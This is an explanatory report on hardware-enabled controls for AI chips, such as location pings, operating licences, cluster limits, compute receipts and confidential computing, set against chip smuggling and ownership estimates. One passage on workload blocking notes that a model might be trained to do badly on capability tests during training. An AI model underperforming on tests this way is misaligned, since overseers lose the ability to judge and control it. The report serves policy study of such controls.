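# Hardware controls against the spread of frontier AI: high-risk data centres or all AI compute?

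## What would be controlled, and what are the two options?

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into an AI chip, or attached to it, that reports or restricts where the chip is and what it runs. AI chips are processors specialised for training or running AI models, and data centres normally use thousands of them. Governments and researchers think these mechanisms might slow proliferation, which is growth in the number of actors who can build, obtain or run a model with a given capability. They worry most about frontier capabilities, which only the most advanced models of the day have, because a terrorist group or a hostile government could use some of them for cyberattacks or to design biological weapons.

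Proposals differ over how many chips should carry the mechanism. Targeted controls would require it only on chips in, or bound for, high-risk data centres, meaning those singled out for their owner, location, models or work. Comprehensive coverage would require it on all new data-centre AI chips above a performance threshold, whoever buys them.

The choice depends partly on how the number of dangerous sites changes over time. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, models what happens after a developer first demonstrates a capability. Hardware improves, algorithms get more efficient and knowledge spreads, so the cost of reproducing the capability tends to fall and more actors find it worth acquiring. A list of dangerous sites that is complete and short enough to manage in one year may therefore miss many such sites a few years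 later.

### Training, weights and inference

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) identifies data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute", as the three technical inputs an AI model needs. During training, chips run large amounts of data through a neural network and adjust the numbers inside it until its outputs improve. Those numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

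Developers measure the work of training in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is an example of a compute threshold. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2022, performs very roughly 10¹⁵ such operations a second, so one H100 would need about three centuries to reach that threshold. Developers therefore train with clusters of many thousands of chips.

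After training, a developer may fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on narrower data to make it more useful for some purpose. This usually takes far less compute than the original training. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code, is called inference. One inference takes almost no compute compared with a training run, but popular services perform so many that inference uses most of the world's AI compute, according to an estimate by Sastry and colleagues.

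According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in capability come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after initial training, such as letting a model use more compute while it generates an output. Larger initial training runs still help. A rule that covers only initial training therefore misses a growing part of what makes a model capable. It also does not address theft, because a thief who copies the weights does not have to train the model and needs only enough chips for inference and perhaps some fine-tuning.

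### Why chips

Chips are physical objects, unlike data, code and weights, which are files that anyone with a copy can duplicate at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why this makes chips a good point of control: authorities can detect large collections of them, keep people from getting them, measure how much work they can do, and reach most of the supply through a handful of firms.

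By late 2025 the five largest designers of AI chips had shipped roughly 20 million of them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Nvidia sold about half of them, and its chips supplied over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the fast memory that goes into them, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest features onto silicon.

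Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the computing capacity in Epoch AI's ownership data at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The data do not cover every owner. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. This is only a rough guide to real performance.

Large sites are also hard to hide because they use so much power. A modern AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and frontier projects use tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. A cluster of 100,000 needs about 100 megawatts, excluding cooling.

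Even so, no one knows where all the chips are. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Much of this is hidden capacity, meaning chips whose location or operator is unknown to those enforcing a rule. US controls have cut Huawei off from TSMC. It gets its chips from a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for roughly 6% of the chips in 2025. Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that narrow, specialised systems could do harm with small amounts of compute, but they advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy.

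### Scale and function

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) separates two choices that people tend to treat as one. It discusses the flexHEG, a proposed tamper-proof enclosure containing an AI chip and an updateable processor that checks what the chip does. The same two choices arise with simpler devices.

Hardware controls can be targeted or comprehensive in scale, and their function can be verification or enforcement. Under verification, owners may use their chips as they like, but a government or treaty partner can ask for proof of where the chips are or what they have been doing. An owner who refuses, or whose proof reveals a breach, faces an external penalty, such as sanctions or an end to further sales. Under enforcement, the chip itself applies the restriction. It may follow fixed rules that bind all users equally and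 predictably, or an authority may have discretion over particular devices, up to the power to shut down one user's chips. The authority usually exercises this discretion through an operating licence, a signed, expiring permission without which a chip stops working or works only in a limited way.

The two choices give four combinations, here with one example of each from Aarne and Petrie's survey.

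| | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Chips sold to a distrusted buyer report their approximate location, which exposes illegal resale. | Chips sold to a distrusted buyer stop working if a trusted authority declines to renew their operating licence. |
| Comprehensive | Operators of data-centre AI chips everywhere prove that their workloads are small in scale, or are not AI at all. | Every new data-centre AI chip blocks large training runs unless the user has specific authorisation. |

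The combinations differ greatly in how they handle a stolen chip. Verification depends on fear of punishment, and Aarne and Petrie concede that the people most likely to misuse AI are the least likely to respond to pressure or sanctions. They can move the chips out of reach and stop answering verification requests. Targeted enforcement would disable a stolen chip that carries the mechanism, but the thief can look for one that does not. Comprehensive enforcement removes most of those alternatives, because a smuggled chip keeps blocking forbidden work wherever it ends up.

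Even then, a chip's rules cannot simply forbid malicious use. Searching for flaws in a computer system, for example, involves the same computation whether the person means to repair the flaws or exploit them. The rules have to be based on something the chip can check, such as its location, the size of a workload or the identity of the model.

The "comprehensive" option would also not cover all AI compute. Aarne and Petrie apply the word to new data-centre chips, and they expect that governments could exempt the graphics cards in home computers. Chips already in use that lack the mechanism would have to be handled separately, through a census, some oversight and, where possible, recall and refitting. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise says that a significant fraction of the world's compute would stay outside any hardware regime during the transition. That share would shrink only as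 new chips replaced old ones.

### Three meanings of "high-risk facility"

Targeted controls need a target, and the literature has three in mind.

Export-control specialists usually use "high-risk data centre" to mean a site run by an untrusted company or country that might resell its chips or use them for forbidden purposes. The control is meant to stop chips from being passed on to others. Reporting the chips' location can be enough for this, and the mechanism need not reveal anything about the models running on them.

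Researchers who worry about unsafe development use "high-risk data centres" to mean those where companies or governments train, test or hold frontier models. These operators may raise no export-control concerns. Controls there are meant to let a developer prove to rivals and regulators how much compute a training run used, which safety tests the model went through, or whether certain data went into it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if suitable chips were scarce, a developer could use them only for the final tests and still provide much of the reassurance. They see less value in adding enforcement, since a developer willing to break rules openly could switch to chips without the controls. The exception is theft, because chips at such a site could keep a model's weights from moving to any unapproved device. Of the uses for targeted controls at a frontier site, this one bears most directly on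 proliferation.

A third group of sites does sensitive work with AI that need not be at the frontier. Aarne and Petrie's example is a biological laboratory that analyses dangerous data on powerful chips. The laboratory might want to show outsiders that it is doing ordinary analysis, and not training a powerful model on the data, without disclosing its research. To do so, it would also need to ensure that the data cannot leave the building. Military centres raise similar questions, such as whether a state's drones keep a human in the decision. These controls offer reassurance about one activity in one place, but do little to limit how many actors can obtain a frontier model.

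*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a smuggling case that shows why the meaning of "high-risk" matters. A smuggler reportedly set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Controls on frontier developers, laboratories or military sites would not have covered those chips. Controls on untrusted recipients would have helped only if someone had already marked the shell company, or Malaysia, as untrusted. CNAS notes that creating such a company takes hours or days, while exposing one can take years.

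### From export controls to treaties

The debate began with a problem in US export policy. Once a chip has left the country, officials cannot reliably tell who has it or how it is being used, so they restrict whole categories of chips and destinations. In October 2023 the Commerce Department asked for hardware that could limit the training of large models of concern, and suggested that chips with such features might be exempt from the restrictions.

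In January 2024, RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) discussed two mechanisms that could limit the uses of US-designed chips, and how an attacker might defeat them. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), published the same month, distinguished verification from operating licences and recommended mechanisms on all export-controlled data-centre AI chips. This recommendation does not fit neatly into either option, because CNAS wanted a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip but the licence switched on only where a rule required it. CNAS also pointed out that governments need not use the features immediately. Much of the argument over scope depends on whether a writer means installing the mechanisms or activating them.

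The flexHEG proposal, which David Dalrymple originated, moved the discussion towards agreements between states. An August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, proposed putting the device in all high-performance AI chips and argued that this would remove the need for central chip registries, location tracking or human inspections. In the fuller series of April 2025, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned, Aarne and Petrie instead wanted a registry and random inspections. They argued that a system without these would need perfectly tamper-proof devices and no worrying stock of chips without the device, and they thought neither condition likely at the start.

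*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the opening part of the series, also sketched how controls might expand from high-risk data centres to all AI compute. Companies would first adopt secure hardware to protect their models. Governments would then require it in less trusted countries and perhaps in their own most sensitive data centres. After a serious incident, major powers would extend it to frontier developers and soon to other data centres, to rule out secret side projects. On this account the two scopes are successive stages, and the dispute is over how long the targeted stage can safely last while chips without the hardware accumulate.

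In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms for feasibility and found that those most necessary for treaties, including on-chip metering of compute and enforcement in hardware, are also the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. Even at the faster pace, broad coverage would take about five and a half years, and Ansari warns that chip production may be less concentrated by then.

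## How do the hardware controls work, and which exist today?

Location checks are further along than any other hardware control. Nvidia already has software for them, while most of the other mechanisms exist only as designs or as security features built for other purposes. Ansari grades readiness on a four-point scale. A mechanism is "currently deployable" if a production system or functional prototype exists, and "near-term" if it needs engineering but no fundamental research. It "requires R&D" if it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The lowest grade, "speculative", means there is no clear way to build it. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious grade.

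Nearly all the mechanisms depend on digital signatures. The manufacturer stores a secret number, the private key, inside each chip and keeps a matching public key. The chip signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that this chip signed it and that nobody has altered it since. Many chips also check signatures on their firmware, the low-level software that controls them, and will not start if the manufacturer did not sign it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that some controls may therefore need only a software update.

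| Mechanism | What the chip does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location ping | Answers a timed message from a trusted server | In use, through Nvidia's software |
| Operating licence | Stops when a signed allowance runs out | Proposed |
| Region lock | Stops unless it can confirm that it is near an approved server | Proposed |
| Cluster limit | Refuses fast connections to more than a set number of chips | Proposed, though encrypted connections exist |
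| Compute receipt | Signs a count of the operations it has performed | Proposed, though basic counters exist |
| Workload block | Refuses work that fits a forbidden description | Proposed, though researchers have tested classifiers |
| Controlled deployment | Decrypts a model only if the chip is on an approved list | Partly in use, through confidential computing |

### Location pings

A ping is a short message that one computer sends to another to see how long the reply takes. For location verification, a trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, pings the AI chip. The landmark sends a random number, which the chip signs with its private key and returns. The landmark times the reply, checks the signature and calculates how far away the chip could be. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance, and a computer nearer the landmark cannot answer instead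 because it does not have the key.

The calculation starts from the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip must be within 5 × 300 = 1,500 km. If the signal went only through ordinary optical fibre, where light travels at about 200 km per millisecond, the limit falls to 1,000 km. But microwave links carry signals through air at almost the full speed of light, so a regulator who wants a limit that holds for any network should use 1,500 km.

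A ping gives the chip's maximum distance from the landmark but not its exact position, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The chip needs time to sign the number, routers need time to pass it on, and cables rarely run in a straight line. These delays can only make the chip look farther away than it is. A chip in the building next to the landmark might also take 10 milliseconds to answer if the network is slow.

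That can still be enough for an export rule. Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away, and even a perfect connection would need about 13 milliseconds for the round trip, so the chip is not in Hainan or anywhere farther north in China, and its owner can be cleared. If the reply takes 25 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,750 km, an area that includes much of China, but it may still be in Singapore. A slow reply is therefore only a reason to look further, perhaps with a ping from another landmark.

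Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must be inside all of their circles. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* estimates that fewer than 500 landmarks would be needed worldwide, and reports that a firmware update would be enough for chips to respond to them. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Pings are much less precise than GPS, but IAPS favoured them because they are harder to fake.

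Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which machines sold together keep checking that the others are still nearby. The checks don't reveal exactly where the machines are, but a smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid detection.

### The CSET study

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, published the most detailed recent assessment of these methods in September 2026. *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, considers five methods: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, pings and attempts to infer a chip's position from the networks it connects to.

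In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview that CSET published in October, Feldgoise told Tavenner that only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria for tracking chips: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. The other methods were not secure enough, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

To choose between pings and inspections, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would be expected to detect. In every scenario, pings were expected to detect at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections. Pings also scale better, because an inspector has to visit more sites as companies install more chips, while a server can send more messages.

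CSET calls the cost of a ping system "feasible but non-trivial", which sounds less optimistic than IAPS's estimate of under $1 million. They differ probably in part because IAPS priced a software-only scheme, while CSET wants a permanent institution, with servers to send the pings and collect the results, a record of where every chip is supposed to be, and inspectors to follow up. Because a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, CSET would make one body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, however often the chip changes hands. That role could go to the chip designers, a trusted third party, or the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls. Whichever is chosen, CSET would have an independent, BIS-certified organisation run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

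CSET also advises against choosing one technology immediately. At first, companies would use any method that met the criteria, and BIS could require a particular method after a testing period.

Inspections are needed because a ping can show that something is wrong but not what. A chip that stops responding may be broken, switched off, in a warehouse or in another country. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspections could begin at once, without any new device. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras to make sure that none leave. They would need permission to enter, which a hostile government may refuse.

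CSET thinks location checks would help by giving investigators leads and forcing smugglers to spend money on evasion. But its researchers also say the methods have serious shortcomings that the debate has neglected, including poor accuracy. Pings can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to CSET figures in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so they cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. At fibre speed, a third of a millisecond of unexplained delay is enough to produce an error that large.

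Pings also cannot show who is using a chip. A company in a permitted country can rent its chips over the internet to a customer elsewhere, and the chips will pass every location check. This limits what pings can do about proliferation, since someone who wants to run a dangerous model may be able to rent chips instead of acquiring them.

Pings also reveal little before a chip is installed, because a chip in transit or storage has no power and cannot reply. Partly for this reason, Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a guide to methods that governments could introduce within about a year, recommends combining pings with video and on-site checks. Feldgoise says it is impossible to know exactly how many smugglers the extra cost would deter.

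A signed reply is only as trustworthy as the chip's protection of its key, and physical attacks have defeated the security of some current chips. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware instead of by a stored key. The proof of concept identified previously fingerprinted chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

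### What Nvidia's software does

Nvidia announced its tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips across data centres. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require non-US "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, to use the tool. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool is free. It combines server data with communication delays to judge whether chips are at their authorised locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Customers can then give BIS evidence of their chips' identity and location during an audit.

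Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. It has not said what share of its chips that is, but it would be around 1% of the roughly 10 million that Epoch AI's figures imply it had shipped by late 2025. The requirement will raise that share, though Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not announced a start date, a list of chip models or a penalty for operators who refuse. The tool relies on signed reports, which work only on Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Well-resourced adversaries might still be able to fake a chip's location.

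This is a targeted control, since it applies to one kind of customer outside the United States. The tool is for verification, so it produces evidence but doesn't stop a chip in the wrong place from working. Nvidia wants to keep it that way. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes the company as saying in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers would find and use such a feature. Whether Congress should mandate tracking is a separate political dispute, but feasibility seems to be a weak objection. Nvidia staff privately told a sponsor of the proposed Chip Security Act that the company could meet the bill's tracking requirements, the sponsor says in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

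### Operating licences

A chip with an operating licence turns itself off unless it keeps receiving permission to run, so a thief can't keep it running by disconnecting it from the internet. Disconnecting the chip could defeat the kind of kill switch most people imagine, in which someone sends the chip a signal to turn it off.

The chip first generates a random number. Its operator sends this number, with the chip's identity, to the licensing authority. If the authority approves, it signs a licence that contains the same number and an allowance, such as 30 days of use or a certain amount of computation. The chip checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer built into it, and then counts down the allowance as it works. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it gets another licence. The operator cannot reuse an old licence because it contains the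 wrong number.

This is called offline licensing because the chip does not need a live connection. Someone can carry the licence into the data centre on a memory stick, which matters to operators who keep their machines off the internet for security.

The length of the licence determines how much computing a thief can do with stolen chips. With a full month left on their licence, 1,000 stolen H100s could perform up to 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A one-day licence would cut this by a factor of 30, but a short failure at the licensing authority could then stop lawful data centres around the world.

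Researchers have described several ways to build the mechanism:

- **Firmware.** In a 2024 paper, James Petrie outlined a minimal version that chip makers could add to existing chips through a firmware update. Petrie judged from public documents that the H100 already had the necessary security features, including a block on reinstalling old firmware, and thought chips might support licensing within a year. The design would be vulnerable to physical attack, though an attacker might struggle to repeat the attack on thousands of chips.
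- **Existing counters.** Offline licensing was also one of the two mechanisms in RAND's 2024 study. H100s already contain counters for operations, memory use and data traffic, and RAND suggested adding logic that would enforce a maximum set by the licence. Ansari considers this the cheapest route and the weakest against an adversary, because Nvidia designed the counters for debugging and software can reach them.
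- **Blocks spread across the chip.** Petrie has also proposed scattering thousands of tiny security circuits over the chip, each of which checks licences and can switch off the logic around it. Each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. An attacker would have to disable a great many of them, but no single protective barrier surrounds them all.

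No company is known to sell AI chips with a governmental licence of this kind. The component technologies are familiar, and the firmware version looks much closer to being ready than the others, but nobody has shown that it would withstand a capable attacker.

### Region locks

A region lock combines a location check with a licence. The chip runs only if it can confirm that it is close enough to an approved landmark. The chip does the checking, which reverses the roles in an ordinary ping. It sends a random number to the landmark, times the signed reply and compares the delay with a stored limit. The chip stops running if the reply is late or never comes.

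Petrie and colleagues describe this as an optional rule for flexHEG devices, and O'Gara and colleagues discuss it as a way to deactivate smuggled chips. Nobody has announced a working system. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, says the bill would not require one.

Network delay can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so congestion can make a chip appear to be outside its permitted region. In a verification system that uses pings, this leads to a query from the regulator, but a region lock could shut down a lawful data centre. To avoid this, the chip would need generous limits, repeated attempts or a grace period, each of which makes smuggling slightly easier. Like a ping, a region lock also doesn't stop a remote user from renting a chip that is in its permitted location.

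### Limits on cluster size

The chips in a large training run constantly exchange intermediate results over very fast connections. A cluster limit restricts those connections but leaves each chip at full speed for smaller jobs, so a university or hospital might hardly notice it.

In the other mechanism in RAND's 2024 study, called a "fixed set", the manufacturer or an authority assigns each chip to a group. Chips in a group exchange data at full speed, but have only a slow connection to anything outside it. To enforce this, chips can identify themselves to each other with their private keys and encrypt everything they send. A chip outside the group cannot join because it lacks the keys. O’Gara and colleagues add that the same encryption could prove to an inspector how many chips took part in a training run, and would help protect the model's weights from theft.

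In effect, this limits the speed of training. If an authority allowed groups of 256 H100s, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, a group would need about 15 months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, even if every chip ran at its theoretical peak the whole time. A developer willing to wait could still finish the training run. Faster chips would shorten the wait, so the authority would have to lower the limit on group size for each new generation. Developers could also try to train over the slow connections between groups, and Ansari counts such distributed training among the main threats to controls on compute.

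Nobody has deployed a cluster limit as a safety control. Encrypted connections between chips are closer to ordinary use because companies want them to protect their own data. In April 2025 Petrie and colleagues reported that Nvidia's chips could not yet protect work this way when it ran across several chips, but that Nvidia had suggested its next generation would be able to. Amazon was developing its own network cards to encrypt all traffic between servers.

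### The flexHEG enclosure

Licences, region locks and cluster limits each enforce a simple rule. FlexHEG is an attempt to build one device that could enforce any of these rules, as well as more complicated ones that nobody has written yet. The design has two main parts, a secure enclosure and a guarantee processor.

The enclosure contains the AI chip, or potentially several, along with memory and the guarantee processor. If sensors detect an attempt to open it, a separate circuit erases the secrets inside, including the key that signs the device's statements, so that nobody can use the device to make false claims. The owner or a regulator could also choose a harsher response, in which the circuit permanently disables the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues would keep this circuit independent of the guarantee processor so that no one could trigger it remotely.

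The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read all the instructions and data that enter or leave the chip, encrypt what leaves, and sign statements about what the chip has done. Because it communicates securely with the guarantee processors in other devices, thousands of them can support a single claim about a job that ran across a whole data centre.

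The processor's firmware contains the rules. These could come from the owner, a government, or a group of states that must all agree to any change. The processor could block the AI chip unless someone installs an update at regular intervals, for example every three months. These updates let the rule-makers fix security flaws and change the rules. They also give whoever signs them much the same power as a licensing authority.

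Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source, so that rival states can check it for hidden functions, and the devices to resist even state-level attackers. They are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to be less secure and enforce simpler rules. Ansari adds that, because a single processor enforces everything, an attacker needs to defeat only that processor to defeat the whole system. Ansari also says that nobody has published a measurement of how much the AI chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through the guarantee processor.

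Ansari rates on-chip measurement of compute, including the flexHEG design, as needing R&D. In the near term, Ansari would use the counters already on chips for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and reserve enclosed guarantee processors for cases that need more assurance.

### Receipts for training compute

A compute receipt is a signed statement of how much work a chip did. Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer uses 10,000 H100s. If they run at full speed for a million seconds, or nearly twelve days, each will perform about 10²¹ operations. Each chip's guarantee processor signs a receipt for that total, and the 10,000 receipts add up to about 10²⁵. The guarantee processors can combine the receipts into one claim that the run stayed within the limit, without revealing the exact figure or the model's design.

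A model's count has to carry over from one training session to the next. Otherwise a developer could train to just below the limit, save the weights and resume training from them with the count back at zero. Each receipt must identify the weights at the start and end of its session, so that an inspector can link the receipts into a full history. The devices also have to avoid counting the same operation twice.

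Inspectors might also want to verify that a developer has not trained any larger model, which is harder. A set of flexHEG devices could show that no such model was trained on them. To verify this for a whole country, inspectors would also have to know that there were no other chips, which a receipt cannot prove.

The H100's existing counters could supply rough figures today if the owner is honest. Trustworthy receipts are still only a proposal. They would have to count fine-tuning and other work after the initial training run, or they would understate the computation used to produce the model.

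### Blocking classes of workload

A chip could also block certain kinds of work, such as training very large models, while still running finished ones. To do this, it would have to detect which kind of work it is running.

Some of the evidence comes from outside the chip. Training tends to use a lot of power steadily and move large amounts of data between machines. It also makes unusually heavy use of one operation, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Ansari reports that classifiers using signs such as power, network traffic and processor activity have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Ansari grades these classifiers as ready for cloud companies to use now if their customers cooperate.

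An accuracy of 95% may be good enough to decide which customers to question, but it is poor for blocking jobs automatically. At a data centre that ran 1,000 jobs a day, the classifiers would make about 50 mistakes a day, some of which would interrupt legitimate work. The classifiers have also not been systematically tested against people who disguise their training. Power use alone is even less specific, because climate simulations and financial models also use a lot of electricity. No published study gives the rate of false alarms.

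A guarantee processor would have much better information, since it could read the chip's instructions directly. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it might block training of especially risky types of model above a low compute limit, or require tests during training and halt it if the model became too capable. The second rule has a serious weakness, because a developer might train the model to do badly on the tests, and nobody yet knows how to prevent this reliably, let alone while keeping the developer's work private. On-chip blocking is still only a proposal, and rules about size look more practical for now than rules about content.

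### Controlled deployment

Controlled deployment restricts a model, rather than chips as the mechanisms described so far do, by making its weights unusable on any chip the developer has not approved.

The developer encrypts the weights before they leave the chips that trained them. When an approved customer wants to run the model, the customer's chip sends a signed report of its identity and firmware. The developer checks the report against a list, then sends a decryption key that only that chip can unlock. The chip decrypts the weights and runs the model inside its protected area. The customer can send questions and receive answers, but cannot copy the weights or remove the safeguards that came with them. With a flexHEG device, the developer would not see the questions or answers.

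Much of this already exists as confidential computing. Cloud companies use it to encrypt a customer's data in memory, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it, and to send signed reports of what software is running. It has spread because customers want it, and it is the most mature basis for controls on how a model is used. The enclosures that would protect it from a determined owner with physical access are still at the design stage.

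How much this method would achieve at a particular site depends on who holds the chips. It protects only weights that have stayed encrypted from the start. If a developer publishes a model, or a thief copies the weights before the developer encrypts them, the model will run on any suitable chip unless the chip itself blocks it.

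## How is the spread of frontier capabilities measured?

No single number measures proliferation, because actors can get frontier capabilities in several ways. A company may buy enough chips to train its own model, while a criminal may download someone else's model and run it on a rented server. Counting chips would detect the company's capability but not the criminal's.

Researchers estimate who owns AI chips and where the chips are, measure how many months other models trail the best ones, and try to work out how many actors could train or run a model of a given ability. A control can look successful on one of these measures and useless on another.

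### Chips by owner and by country

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives the most detailed public figures on who owns AI chips. It starts from the revenue that Nvidia and other suppliers report, estimates how many chips that revenue represents, and divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It repeats the calculation with many plausible inputs and reports the median.

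*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites these data for a total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, 15.7 million of them traced to an owning company, but both figures should be in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. The two units are easy to confuse because the number of physical chips was also about 20 million by late 2025. For a single owner, though, the two counts can differ a lot, since a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

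Of the remaining 4.5 million H100-equivalents, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese companies, which Epoch AI groups together. The other 3.36 million, or 17% of the world's total, belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners.

A regulator can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI's survey of data centres, which uses permits, company documents and satellite images, had identified facilities holding only 15% of the 20.2 million. The survey covered only large sites, so a government that searched more thoroughly would find more.

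These totals describe the end of 2025 and are already well out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the global stock tripled during 2025, and the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace holds, companies will add roughly 34 million H100-equivalents during 2026, bringing the total to more than 50 million. The latest shipments are consistent with that growth. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped Google-designed TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Google's entire stock of TPUs at the end of 2025 was equivalent to almost 4 million.

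China's share of the world's AI compute depends on what researchers count. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also gives an estimate, published in October 2026 and based on customs records and domestic production, that about 10% of the compute since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

Smuggling probably explains part of the difference, because the ownership figures exclude smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents to the 1.12 million would raise China's share to about 9%. The two estimates also cover different periods. Neither includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

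Two further errors affect all these figures. Suppliers often record a sale when they deliver chips to a server manufacturer, which can be months before the chips are running in a data centre. H100-equivalents also leave out how quickly a chip can read its memory and exchange data with other chips, which matters for running a large model.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit but cautions that arithmetic speed alone is not enough. For example, Nvidia's H20, designed for China under earlier export rules, counts as only about 0.15 of an H100 even though its memory is faster, so the unit understates how useful a stock of H20s would be for inference. Arithmetic speed can also understate growth. Using an index that includes memory and communication, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for arithmetic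 speed.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the number of smuggled H100-equivalents at 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines an estimate of how many chips left lawful supply chains with an estimate of how many were on sale inside China. In principle the two should be about equal, because smugglers have to both divert the chips and resell them.

The researchers collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 about chips leaving lawful supply chains. The allegations covered about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for nearly 90% of this. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, and Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had some 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Courts have not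 yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China.

The researchers reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. The second step matters most. Based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, they assumed that investigators had detected about 25% of the diverted chips, but considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. (A note in the same report gives the upper end as 60%.) If 200,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged diversion were real, a detection rate of 80% would imply a true total of 250,000, and a rate of 10% would imply 2 million. The median from this method was 530,000.

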